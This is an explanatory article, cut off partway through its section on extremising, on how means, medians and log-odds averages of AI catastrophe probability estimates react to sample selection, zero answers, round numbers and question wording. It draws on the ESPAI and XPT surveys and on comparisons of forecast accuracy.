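# How means, medians and log-odds averages behave when AI catastrophe estimates come from a selected group

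## What are the three ways to average catastrophe estimates, and why does it matter who answers?

Researchers who study opinion about artificial intelligence (AI) often ask people for the probability that AI will cause human extinction, or another disaster on that scale, by a given date. Each person's answer, called a catastrophe estimate, means little without its outcome and time horizon, since extinction by 2100 is a much narrower event than a permanent loss of human control at any date. The answers range from below one in a million to near certainty. Several hundred such numbers are hard to take in at once, so whoever publishes them usually reduces them to a single figure.

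Three ways of averaging catastrophe estimates are common: the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, the median, and the geometric mean of the odds. They can differ severalfold on the same answers. Missing answers also affect each one differently, and some answers are usually missing because people choose whether to work on AI risk, go to a meeting or fill in a survey.

### Five estimates, three averages

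Suppose five people put the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 80%. These figures are invented, but their spread is plausible.

The arithmetic mean ("the mean" for short) is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of people:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n = (0.0001 + 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.80) / 5 = 0.212, or 21.2%.

The person who answered 80% contributes three-quarters of that sum. The person who answered 0.01% adds almost nothing, and lowering that answer to one in a million would barely change the sum.

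The median is the estimate with half the answers below it and half above, here 5%. With an even number of answers, it is conventionally halfway between the middle two. It doesn't depend on how far away the other answers are. If the person at 80% moved to 21%, the median would stay at 5%.

The third summary averages the estimates as log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1−p). A probability of 80% corresponds to odds of 4, and 20% to odds of 0.25. For small probabilities, the odds and the probability are nearly equal. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. On this scale, 50% is zero, and 20% and 80% are equally far from it in opposite directions. The scale has no lower limit, and each tenfold cut in a small probability lowers the log-odds by about 2.3. An answer of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds,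 so the method cannot use it without adjustment.

| Estimate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | −9.21 |
| 1% | 0.0101 | −4.60 |
| 5% | 0.0526 | −2.94 |
| 20% | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| 80% | 4 | +1.39 |

The log-odds add up to −16.75, and a fifth of that is −3.35. Undoing the logarithm gives odds of e^(−3.35) = 0.035, and odds of 0.035 correspond to a probability of 0.035/1.035, or 3.4%. Averaging logarithms amounts to multiplying the odds together and taking the n-th root, which is why this summary has the name geometric mean of odds. "Log-odds average" means the same thing. In general:

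O = [p₁/(1−p₁) × … × pₙ/(1−pₙ)]^(1/n), and the pooled probability is O/(1+O).

So the same five people yield 21.2%, 5% or 3.4%, depending on the method, because they disagree so widely. Philosophers who study how to merge opinions call the mean "linear pooling". They also use "geometric pooling", which is closely related to the log-odds average. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew illustrate both with three epidemiologists who think it 20%, 60% and 70% likely that polio will be gone by 2030. Linear pooling gives 50%. For geometric pooling, they take the geometric mean of the three probabilities that polio will be gone (0.438), do the same for the probabilities that it will not (0.458), and rescale the two results to add up to one. This gives 49%, the same as the odds formula, so the choice between linear and geometric pooling hardly matters when the estimates are moderate.

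Geometric pooling matches the odds formula when the question is yes-or-no. With more than two outcomes, the geometric pool can depend on how finely the question divides them. In another of Elkin and Pettigrew's examples, two forecasters both give "no rain" 50% but disagree about heavy and light rain, and pooling over the three kinds of weather raises "no rain" slightly above 50%. The geometric mean of odds avoids this by using only two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe.

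### Taking away the lowest estimate

If the person at 0.01% doesn't answer, the mean of the remaining four estimates is 1.06/4, or 26.5%. The median is halfway between 5% and 20%, or 12.5%. The log-odds add up to −7.54, so their average is −1.88, which converts back to 13.2%.

The three summaries moved for different reasons. The mean rose by a quarter because the sum is practically unchanged while the divisor dropped from five to four. The median moved towards the next answer up, by an amount that depends on the gap between the answers near the middle. That gap is large in a group of five. Among five hundred people, one absence would usually shift the median very little, though a hundred absences could shift it a good deal. The log-odds average moved because it lost a single term that made up more than half of its total.

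The log-odds average also depends on how low the missing estimate was. If the person who didn't answer had held one in a million instead of 0.01%, the log-odds average of all five would have been 1.4%, and leaving that person out would have raised it to 13.2%. The mean and the median would have moved just as before.

Selection is any process that makes a person's chance of being in a sample depend on their estimate. Its most extreme form is truncation, where everyone below (or above) some cut-off is missing. Dropping the lowest of the five estimates is truncation with a cut-off between 0.01% and 1%. The fraction of people who remain, here four-fifths, is the surviving share. In milder forms, people with some estimates are just less likely to appear, as when half the people at 20% reply but only a tenth of those at 0.01%.

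Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error*, traced such bias to two sources. People may select themselves into the sample. For example, an economist who studies women's wages sees only the wages of women who took jobs. The analyst's rules may also leave people out. Heckman distinguished samples whose data let the analyst estimate each case's chance of inclusion from samples whose data do not. Most catastrophe surveys are of the second kind. An organiser may know how many people ignored the invitation but not what they would have answered.

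### Why low estimates may go missing

Someone who thinks the risk is negligible has little reason to make a career of studying it, attend a talk about it, or spend twenty minutes on a questionnaire about it. This argument is plausible at each of the three stages, though there is little direct evidence for it.

*Selection bias from optimistic experts*, a short analysis by AI Impacts, a research group that polls AI researchers, explains how career choice can bias predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. People's views depend partly on what they know about AI and partly on traits such as general optimism, and optimists are more likely to enter the field. Experts will therefore lean towards early dates for reasons unrelated to their expertise. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* applies the argument to risk. The belief that AI can change the world draws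 people into AI research, and someone who thinks a technology is that powerful may reasonably fear it. The essay suggests that there may be a similar effect among forecasters, since their community overlaps with circles that already worry about extinction.

Polling people at a meeting adds a second filter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll at a Harvard University talk that drew about 180 people. They had chosen to attend an event with a provocative title about AI and existential risk, and only some of them completed the surveys. The paper also notes that selection may lower estimates, because AI researchers chose AI as a career, which could make them rate its dangers lower.

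Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups of AI experts in 2012 and 2013, and urged even those who thought the exercise misguided to reply. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, answered, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Because other sceptics might also have stayed away, Müller and Bostrom personally emailed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents, as they report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Three replied, and their dates for human-level AI did not support that worry. But three replies are very few, and they concern dates rather than catastrophe.

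A decade later Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read through the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts runs among authors at leading AI venues, and declined to take part. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, reports that Dietterich thought many of the questions came from the perspective of people already convinced of the danger. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also ignored the invitation, but for lack of time. Both refusals lower the response rate equally, but they can affect the average differently. Dietterich's may be a case of selection because it was tied to his view of the survey's premise. Mitchell's skews the average only if busy people hold different estimates from people with time to spare, which Mitchell suspects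 may be so, since junior people have fewer emails to answer. Mitchell also objected that the survey had left out the conferences on AI and ethics, which is an example of Heckman's second source of selection, the analyst's own rule. Some critics do respond. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam filled in the questionnaire and later regretted it, so real selection probably excludes critics less completely than truncation, which removes everyone beyond a cutoff.

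Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues knew all this when they ran the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They paid participants and gave as few hints as possible about the subject before people opted in, and their checks found no response bias large enough to change the results much. There is still good reason to expect missing low estimates, but it does not establish how many are missing from any particular survey.

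### Describing a group and forecasting an event

Whether a missing estimate does harm depends on what the average is for. It may describe what a group believes, or it may forecast how likely the catastrophe is.

A description of opinion needs a definite population, such as everyone who published at certain conferences in a certain year. Every member's estimate then counts, whether or not it is well reasoned, and the bias from selection is the gap between a summary of the people who answered and the same summary of the whole population. A forecast should match the facts, so a missing estimate matters only for the information it carried. Leaving out the person at 0.01% makes the average worse if they had thought hard about the question, but may improve it if they had typed a careless number.

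AI Impacts found that researchers who work specifically on artificial general intelligence expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than other AI researchers did. Selection would produce such a gap, but so would greater knowledge, and the gap alone doesn't show which is responsible. If knowledge is the explanation, the specialists' average describes the wider field poorly but is quite possibly the better forecast.

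Conversely, a perfect census can forecast badly. The essay on unreliable probabilities questions whether averaging helps at all here, because most forecasters may share the same biases and there is no past record of AI catastrophes to correct them. Even independent errors can bias the mean. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains that because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, random error tends to push the mean towards 50%. A person whose considered view is 1% can err upwards by many percentage points but downwards by only one. The median avoids this problem, and the log-odds average arguably does too.

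Elkin and Pettigrew list more purposes, including briefing a policymaker, revising one's own opinion and acting on behalf of a group, and conclude that no single method of pooling suits them all. In practice, researchers mix these purposes. Müller and Bostrom stress that their aim was to "gauge the perception" rather than to obtain well-founded predictions, but a paragraph later they offer the experts' answers as reason enough to research the risks. Grace and colleagues are more cautious, calling such predictions one piece of the puzzle. Using a description of expert opinion as a forecast is legitimate, but it needs its own justification, which a high response rate does not provide.

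### Percentage points and ratios

Statisticians measure distortion both as a difference and as a ratio. If the true average is 2% and the estimate is 4%, the estimate is too high by two percentage points, or by a factor of two. *Attenuating the nonresponse bias in hunting bag surveys*, a paper on counting the animals that hunters take, defines bias as the expected estimate minus the true value. It then plots a "bias index", the expected estimate divided by the true value, where 1 means no bias.

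For catastrophe estimates, the two measures can rank the summaries in opposite orders. A second invented group, with estimates of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 80%, has the same extremes as the first but lower estimates in between. The lowest estimate again drops out.

| Group and summary | All five | Lowest missing | Change in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group, mean | 21.2% | 26.5% | +5.3 | 1.25 |
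| First group, median | 5% | 12.5% | +7.5 | 2.5 |
| First group, log-odds average | 3.4% | 13.2% | +9.8 | 3.9 |
| Second group, mean | 17.2% | 21.5% | +4.3 | 1.25 |
| Second group, median | 1% | 3% | +2.0 | 3.0 |
| Second group, log-odds average | 1.15% | 3.68% | +2.5 | 3.2 |

In the first group, the log-odds average is the most distorted both as a ratio and in percentage points. In the second group, it is the most distorted as a ratio, but the mean is the most distorted in percentage points, even though its ratio is the smallest of the three. The person at 80% keeps the mean high, so a change of a quarter is large in percentage points. The median and log-odds average start near 1%, where even tripling adds only two or three points.

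Anyone who claims that selection distorts one average most therefore has to say how they measure distortion, and the same applies to claims about disagreement. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) to estimate the risk of various catastrophes. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* states that the two groups were furthest apart on AI "in percentage point terms". The qualification matters because the gap could be largest for a different risk when measured as a ratio.

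Whether to measure an error in percentage points or as a ratio depends on how the average will be used. Expected harm is the probability times the size of the loss, so for someone weighing a fixed expense against that harm, an error of four points matters equally whether it starts from 1% or from 17%. Ratios matter more to someone who will update the average on new evidence, because evidence multiplies the odds. A finding that raises the odds tenfold turns 1.15% into about 10% and 3.68% into about 28%, so an error of about 2.5 points grows to about 17.

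## How widely are the estimates spread, and what do zeros and round numbers do to each average?

Two collections of catastrophe estimates, ESPAI and the XPT, have public raw data and are large enough to show the spread in detail. ESPAI surveyed AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. In the XPT, forecasters debated one another for months in 2022 before giving their final estimates. Answers in both range from zero to near certainty, so the three averages differ widely. The size of the differences depends partly on how an analyst treats answers of exactly 0% and partly on people's habit of answering in round numbers.

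### What AI researchers answered

In its most general question on the subject, ESPAI asked for the probability, with no deadline, that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace and colleagues received 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 23 percentage points. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalyzed the raw answers and found that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%.

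A standard deviation larger than the mean suggests lopsided answers, since nobody can answer below 0%. In the published figures, half the respondents, about 660 people, answered 5% or less, so together they contribute at most 2.5 of the mean's 16.2 points. The top twentieth, about 66 people, all answered 70% or more and together contribute more, at least 3.5 points.

Kauk also put the question, word for word, to 241 large language models. Their answers had a median of 10.0% and a mean of 10.2%, and the middle 90% lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk warns that these answers probably echo published human opinion rather than reflect independent judgment. They are still a useful contrast because they vary little and their mean and median are nearly equal.

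These are still the latest ESPAI figures, though researchers gave the answers three years ago, in 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) published them in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research two years after collecting them. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024. Its results were "coming soon" when Katja Grace, who leads the survey, posted AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods in October 2025, but they do not seem to have appeared since. Kauk was still using the 2023 answers in November 2026.

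It is also unclear how much of the 5% or 16.2% refers to literal extinction. AI Impacts concedes this and notes that some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments. The XPT's question was narrower, covering only extinction and only up to 2100.

### What forecasters answered

The XPT's participants included 88 superforecasters, 59 experts on AI, nuclear or biological risks, and 15 experts on existential risk in general. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the superforecasters' median was 0.38%, the AI experts' 3%, the nuclear and biological experts' 2% and the general experts' 4.75%. Grace and colleagues list these medians with 95% confidence intervals, which indicate how much each might have differed if the XPT had recruited other people of the same kind. The AI experts' interval runs from 0.49% to 10%, a twentyfold range, because the group was small and its estimates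 varied widely.

Haste does not explain the disagreement well. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither the specialists nor the superforecasters moved the other side much.

Estimates differ far more within the groups than the groups' medians differ from each other. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate is about 100 billion times the lowest, even excluding zeros. Most of the AI experts' estimates lie between one in a thousand and near certainty, with two far below that. The 15 general experts' estimates are closest together but still differ by a factor of ten to a hundred. The spread is wider for nearer deadlines. For extinction by 2030, the AI experts' estimates span roughly ten orders of magnitude.

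For all the groups together, the available summaries are of annual risks. If p is a person's estimate for the whole period, and the risk is the same in each of the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, the annual risk a follows from

p = 1 − (1 − a)^78.

Seven of the 163 forecasters answered exactly 0%. The table covers the other 156.

| | Annual risk | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | 1 in 7.8 trillion | 1 in 100 billion |
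| 5th percentile | 1 in 83 million | about 1 in a million |
| Log-odds average | 0.0055% | about 0.45% |
| Median | 0.013% | 1.0% |
| Mean | 0.12% | between about 4% and 9% |
| 95th percentile | 0.59% | 37% |
| Highest estimate | 3.2% | 92% |

On the annual scale, the mean is 22 times the log-odds average. The ratio is smaller for the whole period because the conversion increases high estimates by a smaller factor than low ones. Small risks grow about 78-fold, but an annual risk of 3.2% becomes a total risk of 92%, not the roughly 250% that multiplying by 78 would give. The conversion keeps the estimates in the same order, so the lowest and highest estimates, the median and the percentiles convert directly. Most people's odds for the period are about 78 times their annual odds, so the log-odds average can be converted by multiplying its odds by 78 and correcting by about 5% for the few people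 with high estimates.

The mean can't be converted directly. Converting the mean annual risk gives 8.9%, which must be too high because it ignores the squeezing. The other figures in the table rule out anything much below 4%, so the mean for the whole period is somewhere between 9 and 20 times the log-odds average. That is a large difference to get from a choice of formula, but it is small compared with the roughly 400,000-fold gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles.

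The mean is above the median and the log-odds average is below it because the estimates are skewed in opposite directions on the two scales. In percentage points, estimates can be at most 1 point below the median of 1%, but some are far above it, which pulls the mean up. In log-odds, the 5th percentile is 9.3 units below the median and the 95th percentile is only 4.1 units above it, so the longer lower tail pulls the average down.

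ESPAI's lower tail may be as long as the XPT's, but its answers can't show it. The XPT's forecasters gave probabilities to many decimal places. A researcher filling in a general questionnaire is more likely to write 0% or 1%, which doesn't distinguish one in a thousand from one in a billion.

### Answers of exactly zero

A forecaster who answers 0% may think extinction by AI is impossible, or may think it is so unlikely that the exact figure isn't worth writing down. The second seems more plausible, because six of the XPT's seven zeros came from superforecasters, who know better than most people what a probability of zero commits them to. ESPAI has more zeros than the XPT. The 5th percentile of ESPAI's answers is 0%, so at least about one researcher in twenty answered zero or something that rounds to it.

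The mean and the median can include a zero like any other number, but a single zero makes the log-odds average zero, whatever the other 162 people answer. If someone else answers 100%, as happened in ESPAI, the log-odds average is undefined.

An analyst who wants a log-odds average therefore has to replace the zeros with some small number or drop them. Suppose k of the n answers are zeros and the analyst replaces each with a tiny probability ε. Those answers then contribute a factor of ε^(k/n) to the pooled odds. Choosing one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) over one in a million (10⁻⁶) multiplies the XPT's pooled odds by

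(10⁻¹² / 10⁻⁶)^(7/163) = 10^(−42/163) ≈ 0.55,

which is the same as dividing them by about 1.8. No forecaster has changed their mind, and both replacements look like reasonable ways of writing "practically zero". The mean changes by about four millionths of a percentage point. The median doesn't change at all, since the seven people are at the bottom of the list either way.

| Treatment of the seven zeros | Log-odds average, AI extinction by 2100 |
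|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.45% |
| Replace with 1 in a million | 0.31% |
| Replace with 1 in 100 billion | 0.19% |
| Replace with 1 in a trillion | 0.17% |

The data are of limited help in choosing between these replacements for zero. One in a million is probably too high, because about eight forecasters gave nonzero estimates below it, and the replacement would rank those who answered zero above them. One in 100 billion, the lowest nonzero estimate, avoids this problem. But using it means that one forecaster's arbitrary choice of a tiny number sets the figure for the seven who answered zero.

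The effect depends on the share of zeros, not on the number of answers. If 5% of answers are zeros, as a minimum reading of ESPAI suggests, replacing them with one in a trillion instead of one in a million halves the pooled odds. Answers of 100% push the other way if the analyst replaces them with 1 − ε, and the effect then depends on the share of zeros minus the share of hundreds. ESPAI's 95th percentile is 70%, so fewer than one in twenty can have answered 100%, and the zeros probably outweigh them.

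Dropping the zeros avoids having to pick a number to replace them. One argument for doing so is that evidence multiplies the odds, so no evidence could change the estimate of someone who really held a probability of zero. On this view, no one can justify that much certainty about AI, so a zero is a mistake and the forecast is more reliable without it.

But dropping zeros truncates the sample by removing everyone below a cut-off just above 0%, which leaves a surviving share of 156/163, or 95.7%. Those removed gave the lowest estimates, and they most likely meant that the risk is minute, which is a coherent opinion. If the average is supposed to describe what the forecasters believed, it should include them.

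Leaving out just these seven people changes the three averages by very different amounts. The mean rises by 4.5%, and the median moves three or four places up the ordered list. The log-odds average becomes 1.4 times what it would be if their answers were replaced with one in a million, or 2.6 times if they were replaced with one in a trillion. Six of the seven are XPT superforecasters, so leaving them out makes the most sceptical group less sceptical.

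Rounded answers can distort a log-odds average even when they aren't exact zeros. AI Impacts says in a footnote that many of ESPAI's 0% and 1% answers might stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but that this doesn't affect the median and barely affects the mean. That is correct for those two averages, which are the ones ESPAI reports, but a log-odds average could change substantially. If, for illustration, a tenth of the respondents wrote 1% but meant one in a million, correcting their answers would lower the mean by 0.1 percentage points and divide the pooled odds by 2.5.

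### Round numbers

Rounding near the middle of the distribution makes the median less responsive to gradual changes in opinion. When most people choose from a few round numbers, such as 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, the median is usually one of those numbers, so it stays the same as opinion shifts and then jumps to another.

On ESPAI's general question, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more, according to Grace and colleagues. If about forty of the 1,321 respondents had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled from 5% to 10%, and the mean would have risen by 0.15 percentage points.

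AI Impacts calculated how the median would change if the least concerned people had dropped out of the survey or skipped the extinction questions. On the most pessimistic assumptions, the true median would be the current 45th percentile, which is still 5% for the three extinction questions combined. So a good many people could lower their estimates without changing the published median, but it would double if a few people raised theirs.

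The three extinction questions differ slightly in wording, and AI Impacts assigned respondents to them at random. Everyone also answered a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assumed such machines would exist and divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

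| Outcome in the 2023 survey | People | Median | Mean | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same as the first row, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Machine intelligence turns out extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

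Extinction caused by losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. But the researchers who were asked the narrower question gave higher answers. The two questions went to different people, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but random assignment should have made the groups similar. Naming a particular cause may have made extinction easier to imagine.

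The narrower wording doubled the median estimate, from 5% to 10%, but raised the mean by a fifth. The median doubled because many people answer in round numbers. The share of people at 10% or more rose from just under half to just over half, which moved the median from one popular answer to the next. This four-point rise has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so it is not much larger than chance could produce. The difference between the means, 3.2 points with a standard error of 1.2, is harder to attribute to chance. The wording effect is therefore probably real, but "twice as high" is a poor description of it. The 2022 wave had the same pattern in much smaller samples, with medians of 5% and 10% and means of 15.7% and 20.5%.

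As one would expect, adding the 100-year deadline lowered the mean by nearly two percentage points and the share of estimates at 10% or more by six. The median stayed at 5%.

The question about extremely bad outcomes has the same median as the general extinction question, but its mean is little more than half as high. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have discouraged them from putting 70% or 80% on one of them. That would lower the highest answers without changing those in the middle. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean answer to the five-outcome question fell by about a third, from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%, so whether concern appears to have dropped depends on which average is used.

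AI Impacts argues that the 5% figure is solid because the questions overlap. If some people give at least 5% for extinction within 100 years, and others give at least 5% for extinction through loss of control, then all of them presumably give at least 5% for the general question, extinction from AI at any time and by any route. The logic is sound, but applied to the loss-of-control question it implies a median of at least 10% for the general question, and the people who answered that question had a median of 5%. The group medians aren't consistent enough to support an estimate more precise than "somewhere around 5% or 10%".

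### Percentages and "1 in X"

Wording had a much larger effect among the public. Alongside the XPT, its organisers surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the organisers first showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, for extinction from any cause, and by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million, for extinction caused by AI.

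The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which was responsible, and either plausibly could be. Percentages get awkward below 1%, where they need decimals, so someone who wants to convey "possible but very unlikely" may round up to a small whole number. The examples include several very rare events, which could have lowered the answers. The "1 in X" format isn't neutral either. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that readers who compare such figures sometimes go by the size of the denominator, and so take a 1 in 700 chance to be greater than a 1 in 500 chance.

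If researchers' answers change as easily, ESPAI's 5% might reflect a far lower real estimate. AI Impacts thinks this unlikely, for several reasons. Someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% but who feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. If 5% means less than 1%, it is also unclear what 10% or 50% means, and it would be odd for many researchers to hold estimates above 10% and hardly any to hold estimates near 5%. AI Impacts adds that the effect has been seen only once, and that nobody has shown that the lower answers are more reliable. Finally, if thinking about rare events made people greatly lower their estimates, those who had thought most about advanced AI should give the lowest numbers, but in ESPAI they give similar or somewhat higher ones.

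The point about whole numbers deals well with simple rounding, but it is a less convincing reply to the follow-up survey, where the median was 5% before it collapsed. The comparison with people who have thought more about AI is the weakest argument, because those people are self-selected. People who find the danger plausible have more reason to keep thinking about it, which could hide any tendency for reflection to lower estimates. Grace and colleagues allow that a similar effect might apply to their respondents to some extent, though quantitative training may protect them from it.

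How much this would matter depends on the average. If everyone in ESPAI who answered 5% or less on the general question really meant something negligible, and everyone else meant what they wrote, the median would drop from 5% to practically nothing, and the log-odds average would also fall sharply. The mean would fall from 16.2% to no lower than about 13.5%. It would fall much further only if the people who answered 30%, 50% or 90% also meant something lower, and the public survey's medians don't show whether people with such high estimates changed them.

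## Which average do forecasting researchers recommend, and what do their arguments assume?

Forecasting researchers don't agree on one average. Many who have compared the methods prefer the geometric mean of odds (the log-odds average), others defend the arithmetic mean for particular uses, and the XPT's organisers report medians. The choice matters for AI risk because the mean of the XPT's estimates is at least nine times their log-odds average. Researchers mostly disagree about which average makes the best forecast, not which best describes the group's opinion, and each side's arguments depend on what the forecasters know and how they learned it.

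### Updating on new evidence

The main theoretical argument for the log-odds average is a property called external Bayesianity. A pooling method has this property if a group always gets the same number whether it pools its estimates and then updates on new evidence, or each member updates first and the group pools afterwards. The definition assumes that the members agree on the evidence's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is going to happen than if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, each member updates by multiplying their odds by that ratio.

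Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 20%. Both then see evidence they consider ten times more likely if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't.

| | Before the evidence | After each expert updates |
|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1% | 9.2% |
| Second expert | 20% | 71.4% |
| Log-odds average | 4.8% | 33.4% |
| Mean | 10.5% | 40.3% |

If we pool the estimates first and then multiply the pooled odds by ten, the log-odds average rises from 4.8% to 33.4%, the same as in the table. The mean rises from 10.5% to 54.0%, well above the 40.3% that comes from updating first. The order doesn't affect the log-odds average because multiplying everyone's odds by ten also multiplies their geometric mean by ten.

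Christian Genest proved in 1984 that geometric pooling is externally Bayesian. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, describe it as arguably the most natural method with this property. Some advocates call it the only one, but on a yes-or-no question the median of an odd number of estimates also has the property, because multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor leaves the same person in the middle. External Bayesianity therefore counts against the mean but doesn't settle the choice between geometric pooling and the median.

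The argument may not even count against the mean. Its critics point out that evidence about the world is also evidence about the experts. In the example, the second expert thought a catastrophe more likely and so gave the evidence about 2.6 times the probability that the first did. If the group started out trusting the two equally, it should now give the second expert 72% of the weight. The weighted mean of the updated estimates is then 0.28 × 9.2% + 0.72 × 71.4%, or 54.0%, the same as pooling first gave. So the mean is inconsistent only if the group doesn't update the weights. On this view, a method that passes the test with fixed, equal weights does so by leaving out what the evidence shows about the experts.

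### Well-informed extremes

Advocates of the log-odds average also like its sensitivity to very low estimates. Suppose an outsider puts an event at 10%, and an insider with private information puts it at 1 in 1,000. The mean is 5.05%, and the log-odds average is 1.04%. If the insider had said 1 in 10,000, the mean would barely change, to 5.005%, while the log-odds average would fall to 0.33%. A single high estimate also limits how low the mean can go. In a group of ten, the mean can't be lower than a tenth of the highest estimate, whatever the other nine believe.

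The example works partly because it stipulates that the person with the extreme estimate knows more. Anyone who knew that would give that person more weight under any method. With equal weights, the argument depends on whether people with extreme estimates tend to be better informed in general, which only data can show.

### Tests of accuracy

In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) compared ways of combining forecasts that more than 1,300 people made about 69 geopolitical events. Their preferred method, which extremises the log-odds average, beat several widely used alternatives. The plain log-odds average did worse than the extremised version but better than the mean and the median.

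A larger set of questions comes from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public events. The table gives results for 847 resolved yes-or-no questions, with a median of 78 forecasters per question. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the forecast probability of what happened. Lower is better on both, and a forecaster who always answered 50% would get a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.693.

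| Method | Brier, equal weights | Log, equal weights | Brier, recent forecasts weighted more | Log, recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds average | 0.130 | 0.409 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Log-odds average, extremised by 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.430 | 0.115 | 0.386 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.438 | 0.122 | 0.392 |

The log-odds average beats the median and the mean in every column. But giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the mean's Brier score by 0.016, twice as much as switching from the mean to the log-odds average did.

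Sceptics think underconfidence could explain these wins. When all the estimates are on the same side of 50%, the log-odds average is always further from 50% than the mean. If the forecasters' probabilities were too close to 50%, any method that gave more extreme answers would have scored better, whether or not it combined the estimates more sensibly.

Metaculus data offer some evidence on whether underconfidence explains the log-odds average's advantage. The site's users were markedly underconfident before 2020 (22% on its own measure) and much less so afterwards (4%). If underconfidence were the whole explanation, the log-odds average should have lost most of its advantage on later questions. On 330 more recent questions, however, the weighted mean's Brier score was still about 4% worse and its log score about 7% worse, much as on the full set. When each average was extremised by the factor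 that suited it best, their Brier scores were identical, but the log-odds average kept a small lead on the log score. Both factors were chosen with hindsight, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that underconfidence explains most of the difference in Brier scores, as the sceptics argue, and that the log-odds average still has some advantage where forecasts are extreme.

A test with the opposite kind of forecaster supports them more strongly. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models for probabilities on prediction-market questions, 94 of which resolved after every model's training data ended. On those 94, the ten cloud-hosted models had a Brier score of 0.312 with the mean, 0.343 with the median and 0.360 with the log-odds average, the reverse of the order on Metaculus. Douven suggests that the mean captured more signal than the median, which is hard to reconcile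 with the paper's finding that the mean of all 15 models ranked true statements above false ones no better than chance. All three scores are worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. The models were often confidently wrong, and the mean probably scored best because it was the least extreme.

Other tests found little difference, or a different winner:

- *ForecastBench* (2024) pooled forecasts from its three best models and got Brier scores of 0.194 for the log-odds average and 0.197 for the median, with a margin of error of more than 0.02.
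- In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), which used the first thirty forecasts on each tournament question, the median generally did better than the mean.
- *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) averaged five runs of the same AI system, and log-odds averaging didn't consistently beat the mean. It did limit the damage from failed runs. If four runs say 95% and the fifth fails and returns 50%, the mean loses nine percentage points and the log-odds average only four.

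Overall, the log-odds average did modestly better than the other averages in tests on human forecasts, by a margin that depended on how confident the forecasters were.

### Extremising

Extremising means multiplying a pooled estimate's log-odds by a factor above 1, which is the same as raising its odds to that power. With a factor of 1.5, a pooled estimate of 80% (odds of 4) rises to 89% (odds of 8), and one of 20% falls to 11%.

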